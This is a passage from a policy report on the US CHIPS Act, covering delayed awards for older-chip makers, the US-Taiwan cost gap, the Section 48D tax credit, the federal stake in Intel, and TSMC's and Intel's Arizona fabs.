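Funding mainly advanced chips makes sense if the law's purpose was to reduce dependence on Taiwan, as the earlier bills and Verhoogen's account suggest. It is much harder to defend as a response to the car-chip shortage, though politicians often used that shortage to argue for the law.

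### What happened to the older chips

The 12 companies with preliminary agreements include several of the best-known makers of older and specialised chips. Wolfspeed was due to receive up to $750 million, Bosch $225 million, Microchip $162 million and Analog Devices $105 million. A preliminary agreement sets out expected terms but does not bind the government to pay. As of 10 June 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no final award for any of the 12. They had been waiting 17 to 29 months, while each of the 19 successful companies had received its final award in less than a year.

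The change of administration is part of the explanation. In March 2025 President Trump asked Congress to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act and use the remaining money to reduce debt. In June his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said a subsidy of 4% or less of a project's value seemed more appropriate than some of the existing awards. But the companies also had problems of their own. Microchip paused its application in late 2024, when demand for its chips was weak, and Wolfspeed filed for bankruptcy protection in June 2025. The car-chip shortage had ended, which removed much of the commercial case for new plants.

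At least two of the 12 have since received final awards. Bosch signed for its full $225 million in July 2026, as Smith reported in *Commerce Signs $225M CHIPS Funding Deal With Bosch for Silicon Carbide Plant* (2026). That is nearly three times what Lutnick's 4% would have allowed. Bosch is converting a plant in Roseville, California, to make chips from silicon carbide, which handles high voltages well and is useful in electric cars. By then it had started producing samples, and it expected to sell the plant's first chips before the end of the year. The chips will be made on 200 mm wafers, according to Semiconductor Today's *Bosch gains $225m US CHIPS funding for $2bn transformation of Roseville fab*.

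The Commerce Department announced the other, much smaller award on 8 December 2026. It provides up to $7.275 million for Rogue Valley Microdevices, which makes MEMS, chips with microscopic moving parts that often serve as sensors (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Direct Funding Agreement with Rogue Valley Microdevices*, 2026). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the department that runs the programme. These two awards leave about $1.3 billion of the preliminary agreements, more than half of it Wolfspeed's.

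Wolfspeed may get federal money another way. In October 2026 the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, offered the company a loan of up to $1.5 billion over 30 years, Dina reported in *Wolfspeed loan* (2026). In return the department would get the right to buy up to 7.5% of the company. Wolfspeed would first use the loan to repay notes due in 2030, so not all of it would pay for new production. The department justified the loan on the grounds that Wolfspeed's materials are used in drones, radars and missile defence. The loan was conditional, and Wolfspeed had received none of it when the local news site Fingerlakes1.com published *Wolfspeed federal loan commitment could support Marcy chip plant* (2026).

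Newer CHIPS Act money has mostly gone to projects other than making older chips. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes a shift from subsidising foundries to supporting the whole range of technologies behind AI computing. *SandboxAQ Wins $500M CHIPS Award for Semiconductor R&D* (Jamison, 2026) reports that SandboxAQ, a company that uses AI to develop materials, won $500 million for research in June 2026. In September, five companies received up to $775 million for quantum computing in exchange for equity, according to *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (Hsiao, 2026). Together these awards are more than five times as large as those to Bosch and Rogue Valley. The comparison is slightly unfair because Congress set aside separate money for research, so funding quantum computing does not necessarily leave less for car-chip fabs.

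Some of the research money may still help with chips that handle power, which were scarce in 2021. In October 2026 the department signed letters of intent, which are not yet awards, for up to $389 million in research on power chips and materials (Evertiq, *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards*, 2026). But the two largest sums are for companies developing fusion power, and another is for a company that wants to deliver power more efficiently to advanced computers.

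AI is also changing what existing recipients do with their awards. In October 2026, GlobalFoundries, one of the two largest recipients for older chips, agreed with the department to move up to $955 million of its award, about 60% of the original sum, to its plants in Malta, New York, and Burlington, Vermont. The total award is unchanged. Semiconductor Today's *GlobalFoundries' CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment* lists silicon photonics, which uses light to carry data between chips, among the technologies the money will fund. Silicon photonics chips do not need a leading-edge process, so the award still supports older nodes, but the company is aiming the chips at data centres and communications networks.

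Chipmakers outside the United States also have commercial reasons to favor advanced chips. In January 2026 the research firm Counterpoint reported that TSMC would cut mature-node capacity at its Fab 14 by 15% to 20% as demand moved to advanced chips. The Congressional Research Service says other major chipmakers also plan to make fewer mature-node chips, but the article it cites is about NAND, the memory used for storage. NAND makers were cutting output in early 2025 because demand had slowed, so the article is weak evidence that foundries in general are leaving mature nodes.

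TSMC's plans in Japan are a clearer example. In 2024, TSMC completed a fab in Kumamoto with Sony and the car-parts maker Denso to produce older chips. It had planned a second fab next door for 6nm chips. By December 2025, the joint venture was losing money, and TSMC had reportedly decided to build the second fab for 2nm chips instead.

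## How the grants, loans, tax credits and equity stakes work

The subsidies are meant to offset the extra cost of making chips in the United States, so their right size depends on that cost. Estimates of the extra cost compared with Taiwan range from under 10% to about 100%, largely because they measure different things.

### How much more an American fab costs

The highest figure is for construction alone. According to a 2025 article in the trade magazine *Semiconductor Digest*, cited by the Congressional Research Service, building a fab takes twice as long and costs twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan. Some analysts attribute part of the delay to a shortage of workers experienced in building fabs.

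But the building is the smaller part of a fab's cost, and the machines inside cost about the same everywhere. Suppose an American fab costs $20 billion, with $6 billion for the building and $14 billion for the machines. If the building would cost half as much in Taiwan, the whole fab would cost $17 billion there. The American fab would then cost about 18% more, even though its building costs twice as much.

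*Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2020), by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, found that building a fab and running it for ten years cost about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan or South Korea. It attributed 40% to 70% of the gap to other governments' subsidies. In 2022 Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said that making chips cost 50% more in the United States, judging by TSMC's older and much smaller plant in Washington State.

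Newer estimates are lower. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights calculated that processing a wafer cost less than 10% more at TSMC's Arizona site than in Taiwan, because most of the cost is machines and very little is labour. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said that year that chips from Arizona would cost her company 5% to 20% more.

| Source | What it compares | Extra cost in the United States |
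|---|---|---|
| *Semiconductor Digest* | Construction of the fab | About 100% |
| Chang | Making chips, from experience at an older plant | 50% |
| Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association | Building and running a fab for ten years, after subsidies abroad | About 30% |
| Su | The price AMD pays | 5% to 20% |
| TechInsights | Processing a wafer | Under 10% |

For a leading-edge fab, a gap of 10% to 30% seems most likely. The 30% comes partly from a trade association that was lobbying for subsidies at the time. The lower figures describe a modern plant that is running, but a price negotiated between two companies also reflects their bargaining power.

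### What this adds to the cost of an accelerator

Even a 30% gap has little effect on the cost of an AI accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, logic dies made up only 13% of the leading designers' spending on components, compared with 63% for memory and 15% for advanced packaging. Logic's share had stayed at 13% to 14% since the start of 2024.

If logic is 14% of the cost of an accelerator's parts and becomes 30% more expensive, the parts cost about 4% more (0.14 × 0.30 = 0.042). If logic becomes only 10% more expensive, the increase is 1.4%. Epoch AI's widest range for logic's share at the end of 2025 is 9% to 19%, which gives an increase of roughly 3% to 6% if logic becomes 30% more expensive.

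The parts for an Nvidia H200 cost about $3,480, so a 4% increase would add roughly $146 to the cost of a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that the whole industry spent $52 billion on AI chip components in 2025. About $7 billion of that was for logic, so making all the logic at a 30% higher cost would have added about $2 billion.

The owners of data centres could easily afford this. But the foundry decides where to build, and it bears the extra cost unless its customers agree to pay more. TSMC's gross margin is 67.7%, so production costs take up about 32% of its revenue. If those costs rose by 30% and prices stayed the same, the margin would fall to 58%. TSMC would still make a lot of money on each wafer, though less than in Taiwan. For a maker of cheap car chips with a gross margin of 40%, the same increase would cut the margin to 22%, and the company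 might not build at all.

### How a company gets an award

The Commerce Department took applications for commercial fabs from February 2023 to June 2024. A company had to show that it could finance and build most of its project itself. If the department thought an award reasonably likely, the two sides signed a preliminary memorandum of terms. The department then examined the proposal in detail (due diligence) and negotiated a final contract.

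The department signed its first preliminary terms in December 2023 and announced its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the law passed. One applicant complained that year that the process had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected". Part of the complication came from goals the Biden administration had added. For example, applicants had to describe what their projects would do for small businesses and for those owned by women, veterans and minorities. The Congressional Research Service notes that fewer criteria might speed up reviews but also weaken accountability and do less to advance those goals.

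By the end of January 2025, the Commerce Department had signed final contracts for 40 projects. Nearly all of the $5.5 billion in loans was for TSMC, and the rest was for SK hynix.

The department pays direct funding in stages after a company signs. The two negotiate a list of milestones, and the department reimburses part of the company's spending as the company completes them. For example, a $1 billion award might have four milestones worth $250 million each: finishing the building, installing the first machines, producing the first wafers and reaching full output. A company that gave up after installing the machines would receive $500 million, and the government would keep the rest. The last milestone in the actual contracts falls in October 2033.

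Paying this way protects the public from funding plants that never open, but the company has to find the money first. Loans can help with that, but they are worth much less to the company than their face value because it has to pay them back. If the government lends $5 billion at one percentage point below the market rate, the company saves $50 million a year in interest. The department can also guarantee a loan from a private lender, which means it covers the loss if the company defaults.

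Companies with awards above $150 million must also share unexpected profits with the government. Each company forecasts its project's cash flows or returns when it applies. If the results exceed the forecast by more than an agreed margin, the company pays part of the excess, up to 75% of its award. This gives companies a reason to forecast high profits, since a higher forecast makes them less likely to owe anything. But a project with high forecast profits also appears to need less help, so inflating the forecast is risky.

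The law bars companies from buying back their own shares with award money, but not with other money. Pollard and Brown criticise this gap in the Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* (2026). Their example is GlobalFoundries, which won up to $1.5 billion, reached its first two milestones in 2025 and announced $500 million of share buybacks in 2026. The department had invited applicants to promise not to buy back shares for five years, but GlobalFoundries made no such promise.

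The objection is that money is interchangeable. A company that has set aside $1 billion for a fab and then receives $1 billion from the government can build the fab with public money and give its own to shareholders. Milestones do not prevent this, because they only ensure that the company builds what it promised. The buybacks suggest that GlobalFoundries was not short of cash, though they don't show that it built any less.

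### Limits on expansion in China

Companies that accept an award also accept ten-year limits on their plants in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Under the Commerce Department's 2023 rules, they may not expand the capacity of an advanced plant there by more than 5%, or of an existing plant for older chips by more than 10%. They can build a new plant for older chips only if at least 85% of its output goes into products that people use in the host country. The government can demand the whole award back from a company that breaks the rules.

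In practice the limits matter mostly for China, where Samsung and SK hynix have large memory plants. An advanced plant there that processes 100,000 wafers a month could add only 5,000. The limits cover new floor space and new production lines, so a company can still replace old machines with better ones if American export controls allow it to buy them. Similarly, a company that expands significantly in China within ten years may have to repay the tax credit.

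### The Section 48D tax credit

The CHIPS Act's tax credit, Section 48D of the tax code, lets a company that builds a qualifying plant claim a fixed share of what it invests. Companies do not compete for the credit or negotiate milestones to receive it, and any number of them can claim it.

The property must be tangible and depreciable, meaning it wears out or loses value over time. The company must have built it or bought it new, and it must be essential to the plant, according to PolicyRisk's *§48D Advanced manufacturing investment credit*. The plant's main purpose must be to make chips or the machines that make them. Clean rooms and lithography machines therefore qualify, while land and ordinary offices do not. The Treasury's rules count packaging as chipmaking, so the credit is available for all three inputs to an accelerator. The credit does not cover chip design, design software, or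 the chemicals and other materials that go into chips. SEMI (2026), the trade association for suppliers to the chip industry, has lobbied Congress to extend the credit and also wants it to cover these.

The original 25% rate applied to property that entered service after 2022, and the 35% rate applies to property that enters service after 2025, as Leddy explains in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*. Congress raised the rate in July 2025 but kept the requirement that construction begin by the end of 2026. A company can do this by starting significant physical work or by spending 5% of the project's cost. The Treasury's rules generally allow ten years to finish, so machines that enter service in the 2030s can still earn the credit.

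A company that owes less tax than the credit is worth can take the difference in cash, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress*. This makes the credit useful even to a chipmaker that is losing money, as Intel was in 2024.

Take a fab that costs $20 billion. If all of it qualifies and enters service after 2025, the credit is $7 billion. At the old rate it would have been $5 billion. The actual figure is usually somewhat lower:

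- If $1 billion goes on land and offices, the credit falls to $6.65 billion.
- If $8 billion of the equipment entered service in 2025 and the rest later, the credit is $2 billion on the first part and $4.2 billion on the second, or $6.2 billion in total.
- A company has to subtract the credit from the costs it later deducts as depreciation. At the federal tax rate of 21%, a $7 billion credit therefore adds about $1.5 billion to its tax bills over the following years and is worth about $5.5 billion after tax.

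A company can receive both the credit and an award. If the same fab also won an award at Samsung's rate, 12.8% of the investment, it would get another $2.6 billion. The total before tax would be $9.6 billion, nearly half the cost of the plant.

Whether the two subsidies are too generous depends on how much more the fab costs in America than in Taiwan. Suppose it also costs $2 billion a year to run, or $40 billion over ten years including construction. If that is 30% more than in Taiwan, the same fab would cost $30.8 billion there, and the two subsidies would almost exactly cover the $9.2 billion gap. If the American fab costs only 10% more, the gap is $3.6 billion, and the tax credit alone is almost twice that. The 30% estimate already accounts for subsidies abroad, but the 10% figure, which is based on wafer costs, may not, so it probably makes the American subsidies look somewhat more generous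 than they are.

### What the credit costs compared with the grants

The credit very likely costs the government more than the grants, although in 2022 the Congressional Budget Office expected it to cost about $24 billion over ten years, well below the $39 billion for manufacturing awards. Its total cost is much harder to estimate because it depends on how much companies build, while Congress appropriated a fixed sum for grants. The U.S. Treasury's *Tax Expenditures FY2027* describes such tax breaks as possible alternatives to spending programmes.

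A later estimate implies a much larger total. Before Congress raised the credit's rate, its Joint Committee on Taxation estimated in *JCT Current Law Baseline Score of Republican Tax Plan* that the increase would cost $8.6 billion through 2034. The Senate's draft at the time appears to have raised the rate from 25% to 30%. If those five percentage points cost $8.6 billion, companies would be claiming the credit on about $172 billion of investment, and the final rate of 35% would cost about $60 billion. That is almost twice the $30.7 billion in direct funding, and it leaves out property that entered service before 2026. If the estimate was instead for the final ten-point increase, the same calculation gives about $30 billion, roughly as much as the direct funding.

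The cost could exceed even $60 billion if companies carry out their plans. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned American investment to $165 billion. If all of that qualified at 35%, TSMC alone could claim $58 billion, nearly nine times its direct award of about $6.6 billion. That figure is a ceiling, because some of the money will go on things that don't qualify and TSMC may begin some of the plants too late.

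ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025) calls the credit "even more important" than the grants and loans. ITIF is a Washington think tank that favours government support for technology. For the largest projects, the credit is plainly worth more money. But it gives the government less control, since it pays for whatever qualifying plants companies want to build. The Commerce Department could have used its awards to favour microcontrollers or packaging, which it cannot do with the credit.

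### The renegotiations since 2025

President Trump entered office believing that his predecessor had paid too much. In March 2025 he set up an office in the Commerce Department, the Investment Accelerator, to run the programme and negotiate better deals. Lutnick thought awards should be 4% or less of a project's value, a limit that nearly all the existing awards exceeded. Only 2 of the 40 projects had awards of 5% or less, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

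A company can meet the 4% standard without giving up any money by promising to invest more. TSMC's award was about 10% of the $65 billion it had planned to spend in Arizona. After TSMC raised its plan to $165 billion, the same award was just under 4%. Micron raised its planned investment to about $200 billion, which reduced its award to roughly 3% of the total, and the department gave it another $275 million. The Congressional Research Service found that no company had publicly agreed to a smaller award by July 2026.

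If companies build everything they have announced, the government will get more factory construction for each dollar it spends. The lower percentages are not yet savings, though, because companies can announce plants at no cost and can delay or cancel those planned for the 2030s.

The standard would be much harder for Samsung to meet. To bring its $4.7 billion award down to 4% of its investment, Samsung would have to increase its Texas investment from $37 billion to almost $119 billion or give up about $3.3 billion of the award. But if the whole $37 billion qualified for the higher tax credit, the increase from 25% to 35% would be worth $3.7 billion, more than Samsung would lose. The 4% standard covers only the grants, and the administration was demanding smaller grants in the same months that Congress was increasing the credit.

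### How Intel's award became a federal stake

Intel's award changed the most. In November 2024 the company won up to $7.9 billion for its commercial fabs, on top of about $3 billion for Secure Enclave, the Defense Department programme. By August 2025 it had received $2.2 billion of the commercial award, and that month the government agreed to exchange the rest of the funding for shares.

Under the new terms, Intel received the remaining $5.7 billion of its commercial award promptly and gave the government about 274 million shares. Another 158 million are in escrow and will be released as Intel receives $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave. In total, the government is paying $8.9 billion for about 432 million shares, or a little over $20 each. The stock was trading at nearly $25 when the two sides announced the deal. The full stake is 9.9% of the company, which makes the government its largest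 shareholder.

Intel no longer has to meet the milestones in its commercial award. The government also gave up its right to share in profits or reclaim money under the old contract. Secure Enclave's own conditions still apply. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

The government can also buy about 240 million more Intel shares, around 5% of the company, at $20 each if Intel ceases to own at least 51% of its foundry business, which runs its factories. If the stock were then trading at $40, the government could make a profit of $4.8 billion at the expense of the other shareholders. Intel's finance chief said this term was meant to discourage a sale of the business. But the right to buy would be worth nothing at a share price of $20 or less. Investors would be most likely to press for a sale when the share price is low, so the term may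 not do much to discourage one then.

The financial argument for federal ownership is that taxpayers can share in any success they help pay for. The government does not expect to get a grant back, so the shares are almost pure gain by comparison. Their potential profit is also uncapped, unlike the government's share under the old profit-sharing rule. Supporters also see a security interest in keeping Intel in business and its fabs American-owned, because it is the only American company that develops leading-edge logic processes. Some analysts hope it can become a "national champion" in advanced chipmaking.

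Critics fear that government ownership will lead to inefficiency and political favouritism. The government now owns part of Intel while funding its competitors, TSMC and Samsung, and deciding on export controls and tariffs that affect all three. Its promise to vote with Intel's board limits its influence inside the company but does not resolve this conflict of interest. The stake's legal basis is also uncertain, and Intel has warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could void the arrangement.

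The loss of the milestones is a more concrete problem, because the original contract let the government withhold money if Intel did not build. Before the deal, Intel had postponed its Ohio fab to 2030, and in July 2025 it said it might cancel the project for lack of customers. The government can now profit from its shares even if Intel succeeds by selling processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan. In return for those shares, it gave up much of its power to make sure the money produced American factories. That looks like a poor exchange for a programme meant to increase domestic manufacturing, unless Intel would otherwise have failed or sold its fabs.

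The administration has applied different terms to different companies. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it. In January 2026 the department offered USA Rare Earth, a magnet and minerals company, $277 million in direct funding and a loan of up to $1.3 billion in return for equity. Applicants therefore cannot know in advance whether they will have to give up equity to receive public money. Companies that claim the tax credit do not give up any shares.

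### Should Congress let the credit expire?

Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants Section 48D to end on schedule. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (2026), Michel calls it a data-centre subsidy and says that letting it expire is the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidising the expansion of AI. Michel does not object to data-centre tax breaks that are open to businesses generally, such as sales tax exemptions for the goods they use. *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies* (2026) argues that these rules are not subsidies because they make the tax system more neutral, whereas Section 48D favours one industry.

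The tax credit is only a small subsidy for data centres' logic chips. At a busy $20 billion fab, a 35% credit reduces the capital cost per wafer, roughly $6,700, by about $2,300. With 51 good accelerator dies on each wafer, the saving is about $46 per accelerator, even if the foundry passes all of it on. The foundry has little reason to do so while accelerators are scarce, and probably keeps most of the benefit. Dies made in Taiwan get no credit.

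Michel's case is stronger for memory, which makes up a much larger share of an accelerator's cost. If subsidised American plants eventually made HBM 10% cheaper, the parts for an accelerator would cost about 6% less. The AI boom also makes it harder to argue that every chipmaker needs help. A company with years of orders from Nvidia might well build in America with a subsidy of less than 35%, or without one.

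Supporters of the credit reply that other countries will keep subsidizing their chip industries. Leddy reports that South Korea and Taiwan offer tax credits for research and that Japan combines tax reductions with grants. In May 2026 a coalition of trade groups urged Congress to extend and widen the credit, citing more than $640 billion of investment in the American chip supply chain (*AMIC Multiassociation Letter*, 2026). By November the announced total had passed $825 billion, according to the Korean news report *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진* (Park, 2026). These totals count plans rather than finished plants, and they don't show how much of the investment the credit caused.

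Pat Gelsinger, who ran Intel when it won its award, wants the American tax credit extended to 2032. Park reports that he compares chips with flat screens: China made almost none in 2004, but after heavy state support it had 72% of the world market for LCD panels in 2024. Gelsinger also points out that the latest phase of China's national chip fund has about $47.5 billion, more than the $39 billion in American manufacturing grants. The $39 billion excludes the tax credit, which is probably larger than the grants.

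His argument about timing is more convincing. A company deciding where to put its next plant needs to know what the rules will be several years from now, so a moderate credit that lasts may attract more new plants than a high one about to end. In 2025, Congress instead raised the rate for plants already under construction and left the deadline for new ones unchanged. Ten extra points on $100 billion of such projects cost $10 billion, and much of that money went to companies that had already decided to build.

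Extending the tax credit would probably matter most to makers of cheaper chips, because they have lower margins and fewer customers willing to pay for an American supply. The Congressional Research Service lists an extension as one way for Congress to support mature-node production. But the existing credit does not distinguish between types of chip, so extending it unchanged would also keep paying TSMC 35% of the cost of its most profitable fabs.

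Extending the tax credit has support in both parties. In August 2026 the Republican chair of the Senate Finance Committee, Mike Crapo, and its senior Democrat, Ron Wyden, jointly called for an extension. An earlier House bill would have kept the credit until the end of 2031 and extended it to materials. On 19 November, John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona, whose states have the main American plants of Samsung and TSMC, introduced a bill to extend the credit by five years. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year, but as of 27 November, according to Park, it had only been sent to the Finance Committee.

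Congress passed another large economic bill, which President Trump signed on 3 December. The White House presented it in *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026) as a way to cut energy costs and speed up construction. The Section 48D tax credit was still due to close to new projects at the end of the month. Unless Congress acts, a company building a $20 billion fab must begin construction by 31 December to claim the credit, which would be worth up to $7 billion.

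## What the subsidised logic fabs have produced

More than four years after the CHIPS Act became law, TSMC and Intel, two of the three companies with large awards for leading-edge logic, are making chips in new fabs near Phoenix, Arizona. TSMC's fab makes 4nm chips, and its largest customer is Apple. Intel's fab makes the company's own processors. The third company, Samsung, planned to open its new fab in Taylor, Texas, in 2024, but the Congressional Research Service recorded no production there in its July 2026 review.

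The companies have announced many more plants than they have opened. The table omits fabs where site work has not begun. A16 is the successor to TSMC's 2nm process, and 18A is Intel's newest process.

| Fab | Node | Status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4nm | Producing | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3nm | Built; machines going in | Planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
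| TSMC Arizona, third fab | 2nm and A16 | Under construction | Planned by the end of the decade |
| TSMC Arizona, fourth fab | 2nm and A16 | Site preparation, as of July 2026 | No date |
| TSMC Arizona, fifth fab | Not specified | Ground broken on 4 December 2026 | No date |
| Intel, Chandler, Arizona | 18A | Producing | Since late 2025 |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | Not specified | Under construction, as of June 2026 | Planned for 2030 |
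| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2nm | No production recorded by July 2026 | Originally planned for 2024 |

### TSMC's first Arizona fab

TSMC says its first Arizona fab began volume production in late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). NIST's award page gives the first half of 2025, but that was a forecast.

The best available estimate of the fab's capacity is 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, but it could be wrong because neither figure comes from TSMC. An encyclopedia article, *TSMC Arizona*, says that the fab began at 10,000 and that TSMC planned to reach 30,000. *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)*, an entry in PolicyRisk's unofficial tracker, gives the same range for 2025.

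Apple probably uses a large part of TSMC's Arizona fab. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) reports that Tim Cook, Apple's executive chair, called Apple the site's first and largest customer. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026, for products including the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch. That would take about 14,000 wafers a month if the average chip measures 100 square millimetres and a wafer holds about 590 good ones, or about 7,000 if the average chip is half that size.

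TSMC's yield in Arizona appears to be good. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* describes it as comparable to that of TSMC's plants in Taiwan, and TrendForce, a research firm, attributes the same statement to C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive. PolicyRisk puts the yield at 92% but doesn't say for which chip. The type of chip matters because a high yield on phone chips doesn't guarantee an equally high yield on accelerators, in Arizona or in Taiwan. If 92% of phone chips measuring 100 square millimetres work, an accelerator die about eight times as large has a 0.92 to the eighth power, or about 51%, chance of being free of defects. Designers can rescue some of the faulty dies by switching off the damaged parts.

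The fab was also contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). TSMC does not report a separate margin for Arizona, but it expects its new overseas fabs to lower its overall gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later.

The first Arizona fab can account for only part of the reduction in TSMC's margin. At $18,500 a wafer, 30,000 wafers a month bring in about $1.7 billion a quarter, less than 4% of TSMC's revenue of $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. To lower the company's margin by 2 points on its own, the fab would need a margin more than 50 points below that of the other plants. TSMC's fab in Japan and its spending on plants that do not yet make chips for sale probably explain much of the reduction.

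### Are AI accelerators made there?

Nvidia has had accelerator dies made in Arizona, but how many is unclear. In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that Arizona was already producing Blackwell chips, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*. That October, Nvidia and TSMC celebrated what they called the first Blackwell wafer made in the US, so the earlier work was probably a trial. They did not say how many wafers would follow.

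If TSMC gave Nvidia 5,000 wafers a month in Arizona, the fab could supply enough dies for about 0.9 million to 1.5 million Blackwell accelerators a year. Each wafer would have 31 to 51 good dies, depending on the yield, which makes 155,000 to 255,000 dies a month, and each accelerator uses two. The fab may have room for this even with Apple as a customer if it has reached close to 30,000 wafers a month, but at 10,000 it would have little to spare.

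These dies are still not finished accelerators. TSMC only began early construction work on its first packaging plant in Arizona in 2026.

AMD is another customer, but the products it has named in Arizona are server processors. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in December 2026 that the company had shipped millions of processors made there (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). AMD (2026) says it has checked that fifth-generation EPYC processors made at the fab work as designed. It plans to make the sixth generation in Arizona on TSMC's 2nm process, which will have to wait for a later fab. Server processors do a different job from accelerators, but data centres need both, and AI agents have increased demand for server processors.

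### What TSMC has only announced

On 4 December 2026, TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab and formally opened an extension of the site, which now covers 2,000 acres. President Trump said at the ceremony that the company's investment had reached $365 billion. TSMC corrected him the same day, saying that the total was still $265 billion and that the extra $100 billion Wei had mentioned was the sum announced in July. The White House stood by the higher figure, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). TSMC's figure is the better one, since TSMC would be spending the money.

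Reports also differ on the number of fabs, mainly because some count packaging plants. TSMC's earlier plan had six wafer fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. In July 2026 the company added at least four plants to the plan, some of them fabs and some for packaging. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives the new total as 12 "leading edge semiconductor and packaging facilities". Deutscher calls them 12 fabs, although at least two will only package chips.

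Only one of the 12 facilities is producing chips. The second fab is receiving its machines, and work of some kind has begun on the third, fourth and fifth fabs and on a packaging plant. The other six are still only planned. When an analyst asked in July for the schedule of the new investment, Wei said it "will depend on the market situation".

TSMC Arizona has more than 3,500 employees, according to the City of Phoenix, and the company expects to have over 18,000 when the site is complete.

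TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) relays a report in the Taiwanese press that customers have already booked all the capacity of four American fabs. If that is right, customers booked the output of three of the four before those fabs had made any wafers. But the report is second-hand, and a booking for a fab that is years from opening may be easier to cancel than an order for next month.

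TSMC may also build outside Arizona. In October 2026 Wei said that the company had sent a team to assess sites in Texas and was discussing using capacity at Terafab, a chip plant planned by Elon Musk, as 张 reports. Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run any such factory, but did not commit to building one.

### How Arizona compares with Taiwan

TSMC's revenue allows a rough estimate of Arizona's share of its worldwide 4nm and 5nm output. The 5nm family, which includes 4nm, brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The same share of its total revenue of $40.2 billion is about $13.3 billion, or about 240,000 wafers a month at $18,500 each. Arizona's 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month would be 4% to 13% of that. The true share could be a little higher, because total revenue also includes packaging and other services.

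TSMC made none of its wafers for the newer 3nm and 2nm processes in the United States. The 3nm process brought in another 30% of wafer revenue that quarter, and 2nm brought in 3%. Shipments of 2nm chips then rose enough to reduce the company's gross margin in the third quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

The second Arizona fab will change this, though perhaps less than PolicyRisk expects. Its tracker lists a target of 50,000 wafers a month, 30,000 of them at 3nm, and a projected share of about 25% of the world's 3nm capacity. But if a 3nm wafer sells for $20,000, TSMC's revenue implies that it already makes about 200,000 a month, so another 30,000 would be about 13% of the new total. TSMC is also adding 3nm fabs in Taiwan and Japan, which would lower the share further.

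Arizona also gets each new process years after Taiwan. TSMC started volume production at 3nm in Taiwan in late 2022, so Arizona will be almost five years behind if production there starts in the third quarter of 2027. The lag may not shrink much at 2nm. TSMC was already selling 2nm chips in the first half of 2026 but has promised 2nm production in Arizona only by the end of the decade.

| | Newest node at TSMC Arizona | Newest node at TSMC in Taiwan |
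|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 4nm | 2nm |
| End of 2027, as planned | 3nm | 2nm and its variants, with trial production of A14 |
| End of the decade, as planned | 2nm and A16 | A14 and its variants |

A14 is the generation after 2nm. TSMC plans to start volume production in 2028 and to follow with two improved versions in 2029. It says it will also make A14 chips in Arizona, and AMD intends to buy them, but neither company has given a date. In the table, we assume that Taiwan will get A14 first, as it did with earlier nodes.

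The gap is smaller for AI accelerators, because their designers often use a process that phone makers adopted a few years earlier, partly because yields on very large dies are poor when a process is new. Nvidia used 4nm for Blackwell after Apple had moved its best phone chips to 3nm. The first Arizona fab could therefore make a current accelerator when it opened. But Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses 3nm, and all of its logic dies will have to come from outside the United States for the first year or so.

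TSMC often says that about 30% of its capacity at 2nm and newer nodes will be in Arizona once it has completed the fabs it has announced. It gives no date for this, and the figure excludes 3nm and 4nm, where Taiwan produces far more. TSMC was already using the figure when its Arizona plans came to $165 billion. The City of Phoenix still gives it after the increase to $265 billion, so either nobody has updated it or TSMC expects its capacity in Taiwan to grow just as fast. The second explanation is plausible, because TSMC is building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years.

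### Intel in Arizona and Ohio

Intel makes the most advanced chips in Arizona. In October 2025 it announced that its new fab in Chandler was operating, and described its 18A process as the first 2nm-class process developed and made in the United States. The label "2nm-class" is Intel's own. It implies that Arizona is level with Taiwan, but a comparison would also need to account for yield, cost and the number of wafers.

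Intel received the largest direct award for commercial fabs. The first products it made on 18A were its own processors for laptops and servers. Intel also sells an AI accelerator, Gaudi 3, but buys the logic for it from a competitor, TSMC.

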